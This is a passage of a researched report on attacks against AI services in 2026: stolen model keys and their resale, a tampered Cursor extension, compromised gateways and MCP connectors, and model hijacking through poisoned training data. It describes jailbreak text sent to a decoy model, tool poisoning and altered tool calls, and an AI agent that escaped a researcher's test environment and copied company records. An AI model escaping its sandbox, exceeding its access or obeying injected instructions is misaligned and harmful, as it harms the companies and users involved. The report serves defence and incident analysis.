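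Fewer than 0.05% of users had traces in the exposed data, and under 0.01% of customers had API credentials in it. Such percentages are a poor guide to the danger, because in Cursor's case a handful of working credentials was enough to start the chain.

Cursor doesn't say whose credentials the attacker used to access its own software services. Its staff presumably use their own editor, so some of the traces may have come from their sessions. Cursor also doesn't identify the services or the internal system that the last credential came from. It says its monitoring detected the unauthorised activity. It doesn't date the detection but lists it before the tampering, so the attacker may have published the extension while Cursor was already shutting off access elsewhere.

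The extension was a modified copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It carried Anthropic's genuine extension ID (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*), so a user who checked the ID would have noticed nothing wrong. The marketplace delivered it on 29 October from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time.

According to Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, the added code sent the attacker basic details of the computer, such as the user's name and the names of environment variables, but not their values. It also tried to install a backdoor that would let the attacker log in remotely. Uninstalling the extension might not remove the backdoor, because separate scripts would keep running.

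The figure of 5,000 is an upper limit. It counts everyone who requested the affected versions that day, and Cursor says only that these users "potentially received" the malicious copy. Cursor has not published a count of machines on which the backdoor worked. In its first notice, Cursor named one tampered version and reported no evidence of others, but it later added a second.

Anthropic had no part in the failure. The Claude Code extension on Open VSX, the public registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace, was clean throughout. Microsoft said that the malicious copies never appeared in its own marketplace either, and that Anthropic had confirmed its systems were not compromised, as Rojas reports. (The section on compromised software covers other tampered packages and connectors.)

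### One attack or several?

All three customers blame Fireworks, but David notes that no one has publicly confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three cases. As of mid-November, Fireworks had not disclosed how anyone first obtained its internal credentials.

Only in Uber's case do the dates help show which intrusion led to the theft. The intruder accessed Uber's data on 7 October, more than two weeks before the second intrusion, so that theft almost certainly belongs with the first. Notion heard from Fireworks after both intrusions, and Fireworks now says that the losses included datasets in the first and customer data in the second. Cursor's extension appeared five days after the second intrusion, which may point to that one. But Cursor hasn't said when the attacker took its key, and the attacker could have spent most of October working through the traces.

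Fireworks attributes the activity to a financially motivated LLMjacking group that sells stolen model access. Bot Mutiny cautions that this is Fireworks' own claim. Bloomberg's report is narrower than some others. It says the evidence links a criminal group to the early October incident, and that Fireworks gave no information about who was responsible for the later one.

It is odd for a seller of model access to want driving licences and a backdoor on developers' computers. One explanation is that developers' machines often hold API keys for models, and another is that several groups were involved. According to Greig, Google's investigators have found that some groups in this trade specialise in breaking in and then hand over to others. Groups could have passed on stolen Fireworks credentials in the same way, though nobody has published evidence that they did.

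### What limited the harm

If the attacker had been able to alter Cursor's editor, the attack might have reached every user through a routine update. Cursor says it distributes the editor from a separate code-hosting system that the attacker never entered, and that no signing keys, which prove an update is genuine, leaked. The source code that the attacker did reach was archived and not in use.

Ordinary restrictions on users' computers also helped. The backdoor needed administrator rights to turn on remote login, and the extension lacked them on most Windows and Mac machines, so the attacker couldn't have logged in to those. By luck, the malicious code also contained errors, according to Cursor. Cursor then worked with the hosting company to take the attacker's server offline, which cut off any remaining backdoors.

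Cursor replaced all credentials in use across its internal systems, not just those it knew the attacker had. It asked outside services to revoke the customer keys it had found in the data, temporarily switched off some of its features, and moved all its inference work away from Fireworks. Fireworks revoked affected credentials and temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves for some kinds of job, according to 杨. It also moved some training work to a more isolated environment.

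Since the attack, Cursor has expanded network restrictions at its service providers, so that a stolen credential won't work outside its intended location. Such a restriction on the bucket key might have stopped the attack at the first step. It would have helped less against an intruder already on Fireworks' machines, because requests from those machines would have come from an allowed location.

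## Stolen model access and its resale

LLMjacking, which Fireworks blamed for its October breaches, has become a specialized trade. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant described how some groups steal access to AI models and others package and sell it.

### Finding keys and open servers

Sugue reports that in the incidents Mandiant investigated, some attackers took working credentials from public GitHub repositories, where developers sometimes publish them by mistake. Others hijacked the sessions of people who had already logged in. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language news report on the findings, describes a group that Google calls UNC6993. The group got in through a misconfigured key for a service account, which is an account that a program uses instead of a person. It then tried to create more keys, and the charges quickly passed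 $100,000.

A thief who breaks into a hosting platform can collect many keys at once from its customers' environment variables. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, listed nine platforms that disclosed incidents in October, Fireworks among them, and added three more within days. Both work for Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns. They found no single flaw or supplier behind the incidents, but the intruders kept looking for the same thing, stored variables that gave access to AI. (Attackers can also gather keys by tampering with an AI gateway, as the next section describes.)

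Attackers don't need a stolen key to use an exposed model server, a machine that runs a model and answers anyone on the internet, usually because its owner never set up a login. The security firm Symantec set up a decoy to study the people who look for such servers. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*. Most of the senders were looking for models, trying out stolen keys or checking for exposed settings files. Their targets included hastily built test systems, MCP servers and gateways connected to a company's paid accounts. Most AI tools accept requests in the same format, so one scanning program can find them all.

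There were probably far fewer attackers than addresses. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes one operator who used more than 220 addresses against a single target, changing address for almost every request.

Gateways are the most valuable of these targets because they store keys. Wiz examined 3,074 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet and found that 294, nearly one in ten, accepted the example administrator key (The Hacker News, *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways*, 2026). The sample excludes gateways on private networks, whose owners are probably more careful about keys as well.

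A business can be a victim even if it doesn't use AI. In several of Mandiant's cases, attackers with stolen cloud credentials switched on model services that the victim had never activated. If the online shop had no assistant but rented cloud storage, a thief with sufficient permissions could use models and leave the shop with the bill. Google therefore advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation of a model service as a critical incident.

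### Checking that the access works

Thieves test a stolen key before they use or sell it, because it may have expired or may give access only to cheap models. They can test it by requesting an almost empty reply. This costs next to nothing and causes no jump in usage, according to Antipov, which is why Google lists such requests as a warning sign.

Attackers start testing access quickly. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that attackers were trying out stolen AWS credentials within about four and a half hours of slipping malicious code into LiteLLM in October 2026. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, an investigation of a resale marketplace called silver.inc, found that the marketplace's operators typically tested exposed systems two to eight hours after public scanning identified them.

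Read and McCarthy give the most detailed account, which follows two companies' keys after a breach at an unnamed vendor. The table shows what happened to one of the keys.

| Time | Use of the stolen key |
|---|---|
| Within 30 minutes of the theft | One test from a home internet address. The attacker asked for Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, and then for Opus 5.5, which worked |
| The next four days | Between 14 and 120 requests a day, apparently to check that the key still worked |
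| Day four | One request to each of many models from several vendors, sent through dozens of addresses |
| A few hours later | A script looked up the account's usage limits, and heavy traffic began 22 seconds afterwards |
| The next 30 hours | About 800,000 requests, of which about 90% succeeded, until someone disabled the key |

The requests on the second company's key came at the same rate as those on the first, about a minute apart, so a single automated job was probably checking both keys.

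The owner had four days to stop the misuse before it became expensive. Before the theft, most of the key's traffic had come from the vendor's own machines, so an alert for requests from anywhere else could have caught the first test within half an hour of the theft. A spending alert would have been little use during those four days, because a hundred small requests a day are hard to notice in a busy account.

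The key's permissions also helped the thief by allowing requests to be routed through any of the cloud provider's regions. Because the attacker spread the load across regions, only about 6% of requests hit rate limits. Three quarters of the successful requests went to Anthropic's Opus models, which suggests that the attacker, or the attacker's customers, wanted capable models and didn't care what they cost.

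### Pooling and resale

The groups that sell stolen access run what Google calls LLM Mixers, according to Muncaster. A mixer is a gateway much like the online shop's, but its keys are stolen. When a subscriber sends a request, the mixer uses one of these keys to forward it to a model vendor, then returns the genuine model's answer. To the vendor, the request appears to come from a paying customer. A mixer with enough keys can presumably keep running when one owner notices the theft and cancels a key.

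One such service, Jet Night, offered "unlimited" use of advanced models for about $60 a month. David (2026) reports in *LLMjacking* that Google believes the service runs on stolen keys. The price supports that belief, because a seller who paid for the models could not offer it for long. According to Sugue, a token routing service with that offer shifted almost $1 million in model costs to a single victim, and a seller would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in that much. Pillar Security's investigation of silver.inc found the smaller discounts of 40 to 60 per cent mentioned in the first section.

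Many buyers may just want cheap AI. Others may be developers who want to copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, a process called distillation. Vendors try to block customers who do this on a large scale, so access through hundreds of unrelated accounts would be useful to these developers. Two of the October victims, OpenCode and CommandCode, attributed their incidents to attempted distillation. In *Incident Report*, its account of the attack it suffered, the hosting company Railway writes that the attacker was probably after AI keys to sell to "transfer stations", another name for resale gateways, for use in distillation (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). Victims can see what an intruder took much better than they can see who bought it, so this explanation is less certain than the thefts.

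### Who gets the bill

AI vendors generally bill by the token, a short piece of text, and their most capable models cost the most per token. Unit 42 points out that many vendors add up the charges only at the end of a billing period and set no limit on use because an interruption could disrupt a customer's work. The owner of a stolen key may therefore get no warning until the bill arrives.

The losses in the first section, over $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million before anyone revoked the access, come from Mandiant's cases in 2026. The victims were companies in financial services, retail, technology and transportation, in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. In one case, attackers made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or about 17 a second. Antipov links these requests to the Jet Night victim, while Sugue presents the two as separate cases.

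At $100,000 a day, a victim loses about $4,200 an hour. Suppose a thief uses the online shop's key at that rate. If the shop gets an alert after 24 hours and disables the key immediately, it has lost $100,000. If a limit stops all spending after one hour, it has lost about $4,200. A limit in dollars could work even faster. A shop that normally spends $50 a day on its model might set a limit of $500 a day, which the thief would reach in about seven minutes. The real gap between an alert and a limit is likely to be wider, because someone has to read the alert, and it may arrive on a Saturday night. Without either, the shop would owe $1 million after ten days. (The drawback, that a limit also cuts off the shop's own assistant, belongs with the other controls in the section on what customers can do.)

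One attacker repeatedly created and deleted short-lived service accounts while checking the cloud provider's billing page to see how much the victim owed. Google calls this "burn and rotate". An investigator who looks only at accounts that still exist would miss most of this activity.

The breach at Railway, which runs other companies' applications, shows how companies can end up arguing over the charges. According to *$740 тыс. за чужие ИИ-запросы* (Antipov, 2026), an attacker broke into Railway's systems on 20 October and early the next day spent about two and a half hours decrypting customers' environment variables, starting with the keys for AI vendors. Cooper and colleagues put the number of affected workspaces at 100,000 at most, or 1.85% of the total. Railway had removed the attacker by 09:24 UTC on 21 October, but it could not cancel the copied keys because other companies had issued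 them. Only the keys' owners or issuers could do that.

Thieves used the keys to run up about $740,000 in model charges. Railway, a hosting company, has asked the AI vendors for refunds and promised to cover its customers for whatever the vendors refuse. Maldonado (2026), in *Railway pagará 740.000 dólares por claves de IA robadas*, reports that the outcome differs from vendor to vendor, and iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports that the model gateway OpenRouter refused a refund. After the OpenCode breach, some users reported on social media receiving bills for hundreds or thousands of dollars.

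The platforms themselves can lose more than the stolen usage. Zeabur, another hosting company on Wiz's October list, is closing down because of its breach.

### Using a stolen model to attack others

The traditional reason for stealing model access is to avoid paying for it. The operators who found Symantec's decoy in the summer of 2026 wanted a model to run their attacks. They mistook the decoy for an unprotected model and sent it their complete working instructions. According to Markovic, these told the model to scan the internet for new targets, break in through flaws in common web software, steal databases and credentials, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. It could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval.

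The instructions came with about 74 tools for the model to use. They also contained a jailbreak, text meant to stop a commercial model from refusing. Part of the jailbreak described reading secret files as ordinary development work. A day later, the decoy received a request from a different address to decode a string, which was an encoded script for installing mining software.

Symantec writes that the stolen model "does not simply answer questions; it plans and drives the ..." The operators pay nothing for the model and stay anonymous, and if the vendor bans an account for abuse, it is the victim's. Each successful break-in could also give them keys to more models. The decoy never carried out the instructions, so Symantec's evidence shows what the operators intended, but not how often a real model would have complied or whether the agent ever succeeded against a real company.

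Attackers can also use AI in this way without stolen access. Cooper and colleagues believe that attackers used "abliterated" models against Railway. These are models modified to remove their tendency to refuse requests, and an attacker can run one on any suitable machine. Stolen access gives attackers better models for free, and John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, argues that criminals who steal it will use it for large numbers of cheap, automated attacks.

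An unexplained model bill may also be the first visible sign of a wider intrusion. The attackers in Google's cases searched internal code repositories and databases for passwords, and created hidden accounts so they could return. A company that cancels the stolen key and disputes the charges may still have an intruder in its cloud account.

### Northflank, Trigger.dev and WorkOS

Three more companies disclosed intrusions within four days. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) grouped the intrusions together, but they had less in common than it first seemed.

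Northflank, a hosting platform, is a fairly clear case of LLMjacking. On 30 October it told customers to assume that the attacker had decrypted all their environment variables and to replace every key. Later that day it said users had reported unauthorised use of AI keys stored on the platform. According to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026), an alert from Wiz arrived at 11:43 UTC, engineers looked at it a minute later, and they made their first network fix at 12:02. This was too late for some customers. By the end of October Northflank had not said how many customers were affected, how the attacker got in or, as KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026) notes, which AI vendors' keys the attacker had used.

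On 1 November, Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for software developers, published a statement of only a few sentences. In *Security Disclosure*, Allam (2026) wrote that an attacker had accessed the environment variables of some customer organisations, and that the company had blocked the method and emailed the account owners. The statement doesn't mention misuse of AI keys. The theft fits the pattern of the October attacks, but that is weaker evidence of such misuse than Northflank's reports from users.

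WorkOS, which makes login software, doesn't belong in this group. On 2 November, it first said that someone had used an AI-assisted attack tool to get into an internal sales application. It corrected this four days later in *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). The intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment. The researcher had been running it with ARTEX, an open-source framework for AI-driven attacks, to measure its abilities.

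The agent found that the sales application was open to the internet and accepted a weak credential meant for developers' own machines. It first got in on 25 October and copied records in bulk five days later. The records contained business contacts and summaries of customer conversations, and the researcher has confirmed deleting them. Nobody stole or resold model access. Articles from before 6 November may still describe the incident as a criminal attack.

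### How common is LLMjacking?

The trade appears to be growing quickly. By 23 November, McCarthy and Ramati had counted twenty more "related incidents" since the October list, and requests for help from Wiz's incident responders had tripled. Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptocurrency mining from now on.

Wiz's count covers AI-driven attacks on companies, which may or may not lead to stolen model access. Early reports can also easily put an incident in the wrong category, as happened in the WorkOS case. McCarthy and Ramati warn that attacks with ARTEX come from many unrelated operators and don't amount to one campaign. A rise in calls to one security firm could partly reflect publicity, if companies that read about the October breaches then checked for breaches of their own.

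Incident responders also see an unusual sample, because a business that loses $300,000 to a stolen key may call Mandiant, while one that loses $300 will probably just cancel the key and ask for a refund. The largest figures are therefore good evidence of how bad a case can get, but not of the typical loss. Most of them come from firms that sell protection against the problem. Google owns two of these firms, Mandiant and Wiz, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. Railway's figure of $740,000 is useful because Railway was the victim and had no reason to exaggerate its loss.

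No public source gives the share of businesses that have had model access stolen in this way. Model vendors can probably estimate it best, because they know how many customers they have and receive the refund requests.

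## Compromised software between the customer and the model

An intruder in the software that carries a company's requests to its AI models can read every request and reply, and can often collect the API keys for several vendors, whereas a single stolen key gives access to only one account. In March 2026, attackers published two tampered versions of LiteLLM, a widely used AI gateway. Users downloaded them more than 119,000 times before the package index blocked them. Attackers have also used the connectors that give AI agents their tools.

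### Why encryption does not keep a gateway out

Web encryption, known as TLS, protects data between the two ends of a connection. It stops a stranger on the same network from reading a request, but the computer at the far end has to decrypt the request to use it. When the online shop's assistant contacts a gateway, that computer is the gateway. It decrypts the request, chooses a model vendor and opens a second encrypted connection to that vendor, as Xie, Wu and colleagues explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026). The reply returns the same way. Both connections are properly encrypted, but the gateway can read the whole conversation.

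An attacker who controls the gateway can therefore:

- copy prompts and replies, including any customer records the assistant has looked up
- collect the gateway's own keys for model vendors, and any passwords or tokens that appear in a conversation
- change the shop's instructions before the model reads them, or the answer before the shopper does
- change a tool call before it reaches the assistant's program

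Copying messages between the customer and the model leaves nothing for the customer to notice. Changing a tool call is riskier for the attacker but can do more damage, because the customer's program carries out the altered call. For example, changing two letters in the name of a software package could make a coding agent install the attacker's package from a registry the company trusts.

Researchers usually use the terms "router" or "relay" for a gateway run by an outside party, and a request may pass through several. Blake Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post on router research, gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller. The reseller buys from an aggregator, and the aggregator uses the commercial router OpenRouter, which passes the request to the company that runs the model. The developer chose only the reseller and cannot see the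 rest of the chain, but every company in the chain can read and alter the traffic.

### One altered tool call

Suppose an attacker controls the shop's gateway, and a shopper asks for a copy of an invoice. The model returns a tool call that emails the invoice to the shopper's address. The gateway adds the attacker's address as a blind copy and passes the call on. Because the call uses a recognized tool and every field is filled in correctly, the assistant's program sends the email.

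The program's next request to the model contains the conversation so far, including the altered call. The gateway removes the extra address before forwarding the request, so the vendor receives the call as its model wrote it.

| Party | What its logs or inbox contain |
|---|---|
| Model vendor | A call that emails the invoice to the shopper, then a report that the email went out |
| Assistant program | A valid call that emails the invoice to the shopper, with a blind copy to a second address |
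| Shopper | The invoice, as requested |

The shop's email log does contain the second address, but someone reading only that log would probably think the address came from the model. To find out that it didn't, the shop would have to get the vendor's log by some route other than the gateway and compare the two. The program can't make this check itself. According to Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, no model vendor enforces a cryptographic check that a reply has reached the customer unchanged.

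### LiteLLM, 24 March 2026

LiteLLM is open-source software that a company can run as a gateway or build into its own programs. Developers and their automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

The attack on LiteLLM started with Trivy, a free security scanner that software projects run automatically on their code. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, trace the Trivy breach to an automated GitHub job that outsiders could trigger by proposing a change to the code. PyPI advises projects to avoid this type of job. Blake Crosley dates the first misuse of the job to late February. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates the Trivy compromise to 19 March and links it to a wider campaign by a group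 called TeamPCP. The group then tampered with JavaScript packages and tools from the security company Checkmarx before reaching LiteLLM.

LiteLLM ran Trivy in the system that builds and publishes its releases. In *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer blame three weaknesses in that system. It fetched Trivy without specifying a fixed version, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. They believe the tampered scanner ran as usual and read those credentials along with everything else there.

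The attackers then uploaded finished packages directly to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's public source code, so someone who reviewed the code on GitHub that morning would have found nothing wrong.

The timeline draws on LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), PyPI's report, and a sequence of events from the security firm Integrity360. PyPI's report gives durations rather than clock times, so the two times based on it are calculated from the first upload.

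| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload version 1.82.7 | LiteLLM |
| 10:52 | Attackers upload version 1.82.8 | Integrity360 |
| 11:48 | The company FutureSearch discovers the malware | Integrity360 |
| 11:58 | PyPI receives its first report | PyPI |
| 12:44 | Bots flood the public discussion on GitHub, and the attackers close it | Integrity360 |
| 13:11 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM, which stops downloads | PyPI |
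| By 16:00 | LiteLLM and PyPI have deleted both versions | LiteLLM |

Version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM contained malicious code in the part that runs the gateway. Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* explains that version 1.82.8 added a file that ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. The malware searched for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys administrators use to log in to servers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. On a machine running a gateway, the environment variables may include the company's keys for all its model vendors.

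The attack was discovered largely by luck, because a bug in the startup file of 1.82.8 made the malware launch ever more copies of itself until it crashed a machine at FutureSearch. The less conspicuous 1.82.7 took longer to spot, and FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) added it to the warning only at 12:30, almost two hours after the upload. By then the attackers apparently also controlled a maintainer's GitHub account, which they used to close the public discussion as "not planned".

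LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI imposed the quarantine, and because 40 minutes would mean the downloads had stopped before FutureSearch found the problem. The security firm Snyk estimates about three hours in *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. LiteLLM itself tells anyone who installed the package before 16:00 to check for the malware.

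The 119,000 downloads are not a count of victims. Automated systems may install the same package many times a day, and some run in temporary environments with few secrets to steal. But a company could also be affected without choosing LiteLLM, because other AI tools install it as a component. PyPI calculates that 40 to 50 per cent of installations were set to take the newest version. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged gateway were not affected because it specified exact versions of its components (see the section on what customers can do).

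LiteLLM's account describes credential theft and does not mention altered prompts or tool calls. Liu and colleagues cite the case because code running between the customer and the model could have altered them. LiteLLM and PyPI both trace the attack to stolen publishing credentials. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* instead attributes it to "dependency confusion", in which a public package takes the place of a private one with the same name.

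LiteLLM replaced its credentials, hired Mandiant and paused releases until 30 March, when it published a clean version from a rebuilt system. Meanwhile, on 27 March, attackers published tampered versions of another Python package, Telnyx, and these stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware steals publishing credentials from developers' machines, and attackers use those credentials to tamper with the next package. PyPI's publishing tokens are long-lived, so a thief can still use one long after a break-in that nobody noticed.

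A gateway can also leak vendors' keys through an ordinary flaw, even if nobody has tampered with it. A gateway usually issues its own key to each program that uses it, so the programs never handle the vendors' keys. Blake Crosley reports that in versions of LiteLLM from before August 2026, anyone with a gateway-issued key could make the gateway send its stored vendor keys to a server of their choice. If the shop had given a contractor a key with a small spending limit, the contractor could have used it to obtain vendor keys without that limit. LiteLLM began releasing fixes on 9 August and disclosed the flaw on 26 August.

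### How MCP servers fail

The assistant's program sits between the gateway and the MCP server. An MCP server usually can't read the whole conversation, but it handles whatever the tool handles, with the permissions the customer gave it, and it can return false results.

Someone can publish a counterfeit connector under a trusted company's name. A legitimate connector can also become malicious after a customer has approved it, because its owner turns dishonest or an attacker takes over the owner's account. Security researchers call this a "rug pull". The customer reviewed only the old version, and an automatic update may install the new one without anyone checking it.

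An attacker can also put instructions in a tool's description. Each MCP server supplies short descriptions of its tools, which the assistant's program passes to the model. The description of an order-lookup tool could include an instruction to read a file of passwords first and include it in the call. The connector's code might contain nothing malicious, since the model reads and sends the file. Researchers call this tool poisoning. It is a form of prompt injection, which a later section covers.

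### The counterfeit Postmark connector

Businesses use Postmark to send email such as receipts and password resets. In September 2025 a developer copied the code of Postmark's official MCP server from GitHub and published it on npm, the public index of JavaScript packages, as "postmark-mcp". Postmark had no part in this and had never published the server on npm.

The first 15 versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The gateway example involved the same change at the other end of the tool call. When the agent used the connector to send an email, the email arrived and the connector reported success. The package had a name its users trusted, as did the tampered extension that Cursor's marketplace delivered a year later.

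The security company Koi found the extra line after its monitoring software flagged a change in the package's behaviour. The developer didn't answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. That prevented new installations, but copies already on customers' machines kept forwarding email until someone removed them.

Koi acknowledges that its damage figures are guesses. From 1,500 downloads a week, it assumed that a fifth were in active use and estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day. But The Hacker News (2025) puts total downloads at 1,643, which suggests that the package had existed for little more than a week. It dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. Koi warns of tools that work normally for months before becoming malicious. That could well happen, but this developer seems to have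 waited only two days, using 15 clean versions as cover. A customer who refused to install software that was only a week old would have avoided the malicious version.

### How often connectors change

For *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), Kraishan collected every entry in the official MCP registry in August 2026. The registry listed 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. About 51% of those had changed their advertised description, packages or internet addresses between versions, and 40.6% had done so "silently", meaning their names and identifiers stayed the same while the content or destination changed.

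The silent changes are less alarming than their percentage suggests, because Kraishan counts any rewritten description as one, and 36% of the servers had rewritten theirs, often perhaps just to fix the wording. The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying, because a customer's assistant would start sending its data to a different computer without any notice. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but the registry offers no way to tell a routine move from a takeover. It also doesn't record tool definitions, so a change in what a tool does would not appear there.

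Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% have a serious one, usually that anyone who can reach the server can use it. The scan found none of the obvious tool poisoning that researchers have demonstrated. The study is better evidence about careless connectors than about malicious ones, because the scanner would have missed disguised instructions. It would probably also have missed the Postmark counterfeit, since none of its eight categories covers a connector that quietly copies email.

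Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested live servers on the public internet in July 2026. Of the 414 examined in detail, 91.8% did not use OAuth, and the tests uncovered 68 flaws serious enough to report to the owners. The 91.8% is not directly comparable with Kraishan's much lower figure, because Padilla looked only at servers that anyone could reach online, while many in the registry run on the user's own computer. Some servers without OAuth may use another kind of login or offer only public information.

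Neither study provides much evidence about the official connectors of large software companies. The median server in Kraishan's census had one star on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, and half the servers that ever changed did so on the day they first appeared. Before correction for false alarms, 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers had a serious finding, compared with 11.1% of all servers. A well-known name therefore offers some reassurance, provided the connector really comes from the company it names.

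### Measuring malicious routers

Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid routers, bought on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment and carried out every tool call that came back. They also planted decoy credentials in the traffic to see whether anyone used them.

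Nine routers, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen free routers received a decoy AWS credential that someone later used, and one led to the theft of a small amount of cryptocurrency. The study found only one bad router among the 28 paid ones, which is too few to show whether paying makes a customer safer.

Two of the nine routers concealed their tampering by limiting when it happened. One began only after the first 50 requests. The other altered tool calls only when the agent was working on a Rust or Go project and running commands without asking for approval. A customer who tried either router for an afternoon might well have found nothing wrong. The sample may contain more such routers, since the researchers could find only the triggers that their tests set off.

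The team also showed how an honest router can come to depend on a dishonest one. They set up poorly protected routers as decoys, and strangers began to send other people's traffic through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens of text and exposed 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without approval, so the router's owner could have altered a command and the agent would have run it immediately. The users had presumably never heard of these routers. Some of the resale services in the previous section may create similar chains, because they also buy or steal access wherever they can.

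A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found much less. It tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, and found no confirmed malicious insertion in 3,332 responses to coding and setup questions. Four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls after the researchers had switched tools off, 24 of them from a single relay. The calls named a harmless dummy tool, and none appeared when the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. A software fault could explain them as easily as tampering.

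Wu and colleagues found clearer problems with billing. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the model vendor did. The researchers could check the account balance at one of the five, and that relay had charged for the extra tokens. It might have been adding long hidden instructions to each request or inflating the count, and the customer could not tell which.

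The two results are compatible. Liu and colleagues drew mostly on Chinese-language markets and free services, while Wu and colleagues included only services with an English-language site that took credit cards or PayPal. Wu and colleagues also sent single questions, used no real credentials and ran no commands, so the router that waited for coding sessions running without approval would have passed their test.

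Neither sample was random, so nine in 428 is not the overall rate of malicious routers. It is also not direct evidence about established vendors, because Liu and colleagues left out routers built for large companies and didn't test OpenRouter or LiteLLM. A vendor with a contract, a reputation and a legal address has much more to lose from altering its customers' tool calls than an anonymous seller does. The LiteLLM compromise is more relevant to a business that uses such a vendor, because the danger there came from a break-in at an honest supplier. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) also points out that the router studies count bad routers rather than harmed customers. Whether an altered tool call does damage depends on the agent that receives it and on whether a person has to approve the command first.

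## Models that are replaced or retrained by an attacker

A business with a clean gateway and trustworthy connectors can still send its requests to a model that an attacker has changed. The attacker may add training data that teaches the model something its owner never intended, or may get the owner to load a different model. Researchers had studied harmful training data for years before three of them showed in 2021 that it could give a model a hidden second task. Later experiments with hidden tasks have mostly used small image classifiers. Fake models are the more practical danger, and in May 2026 a security firm found one that stole passwords.

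### Hiding a second task in the training data

In 2021, Salem and colleagues introduced "model hijacking", an attack on image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. The attacker needs only a way to add pictures to the training data, not access to the model or the program that trains it. This is possible when a company collects data from many contributors. Once the model is in service, the attacker submits pictures like any other user and uses the model for a task its owner did not intend.

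Suppose the online shop trains a classifier to sort photos of returned goods into shoes, shirts and bags, and lets shoppers upload photos to it. A thief has thousands of stolen document scans and wants to sort them by type. The thief starts by pairing the shop's labels with three new ones:

| Position in the list | Shop's label | Thief's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shoes | Passport |
| 2 | Shirts | Driving licence |
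| 3 | Bags | Bank card |

Salem and colleagues also paired labels by position, without regard to meaning. For example, an attacker makes training pictures from driving licences, labels them "shirts" and secretly adds them to a shop's training data, then does the same for other types of document. After training, when the attacker uploads a new licence scan, the model labels it "shirts" and the attacker files it under driving licences.

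Driving licences would stand out in a collection of clothing photos, so the attacker disguises them with a separate model, the Camouflager. It takes an ordinary picture *o*, such as a photo of a shirt, and the attacker's picture *h*, and produces a combined picture *c*. Its training makes this sum as small as possible:

|*c* − *o*| + |*F*(*c*) − *F*(*h*)|

The first term adds up the pixel-by-pixel differences between the disguised picture and the ordinary one, so a small value means that the disguised licence looks like a shirt. *F* is a ready-made image model that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its features. The second term is small when the disguised picture still has the features of a licence. The shop's classifier can learn from these features even though a person checking the collection sees mainly the pixels.

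This works less well when the attacker's pictures resemble the owner's. For such cases, Salem and colleagues subtracted a third term, |*F*(*c*) − *F*(*o*)|, which rewards the Camouflager for moving the features away from those of the ordinary picture. In either version, the shop then trains its classifier as usual, and the classifier learns both tasks by learning the label of every training picture.

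### How well it worked

The experiments used three standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of animals and vehicles) and CelebA (celebrity faces, which the researchers sorted into eight classes by whether the person wore make-up, was smiling and had an open mouth). The clean models' accuracies in the table are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

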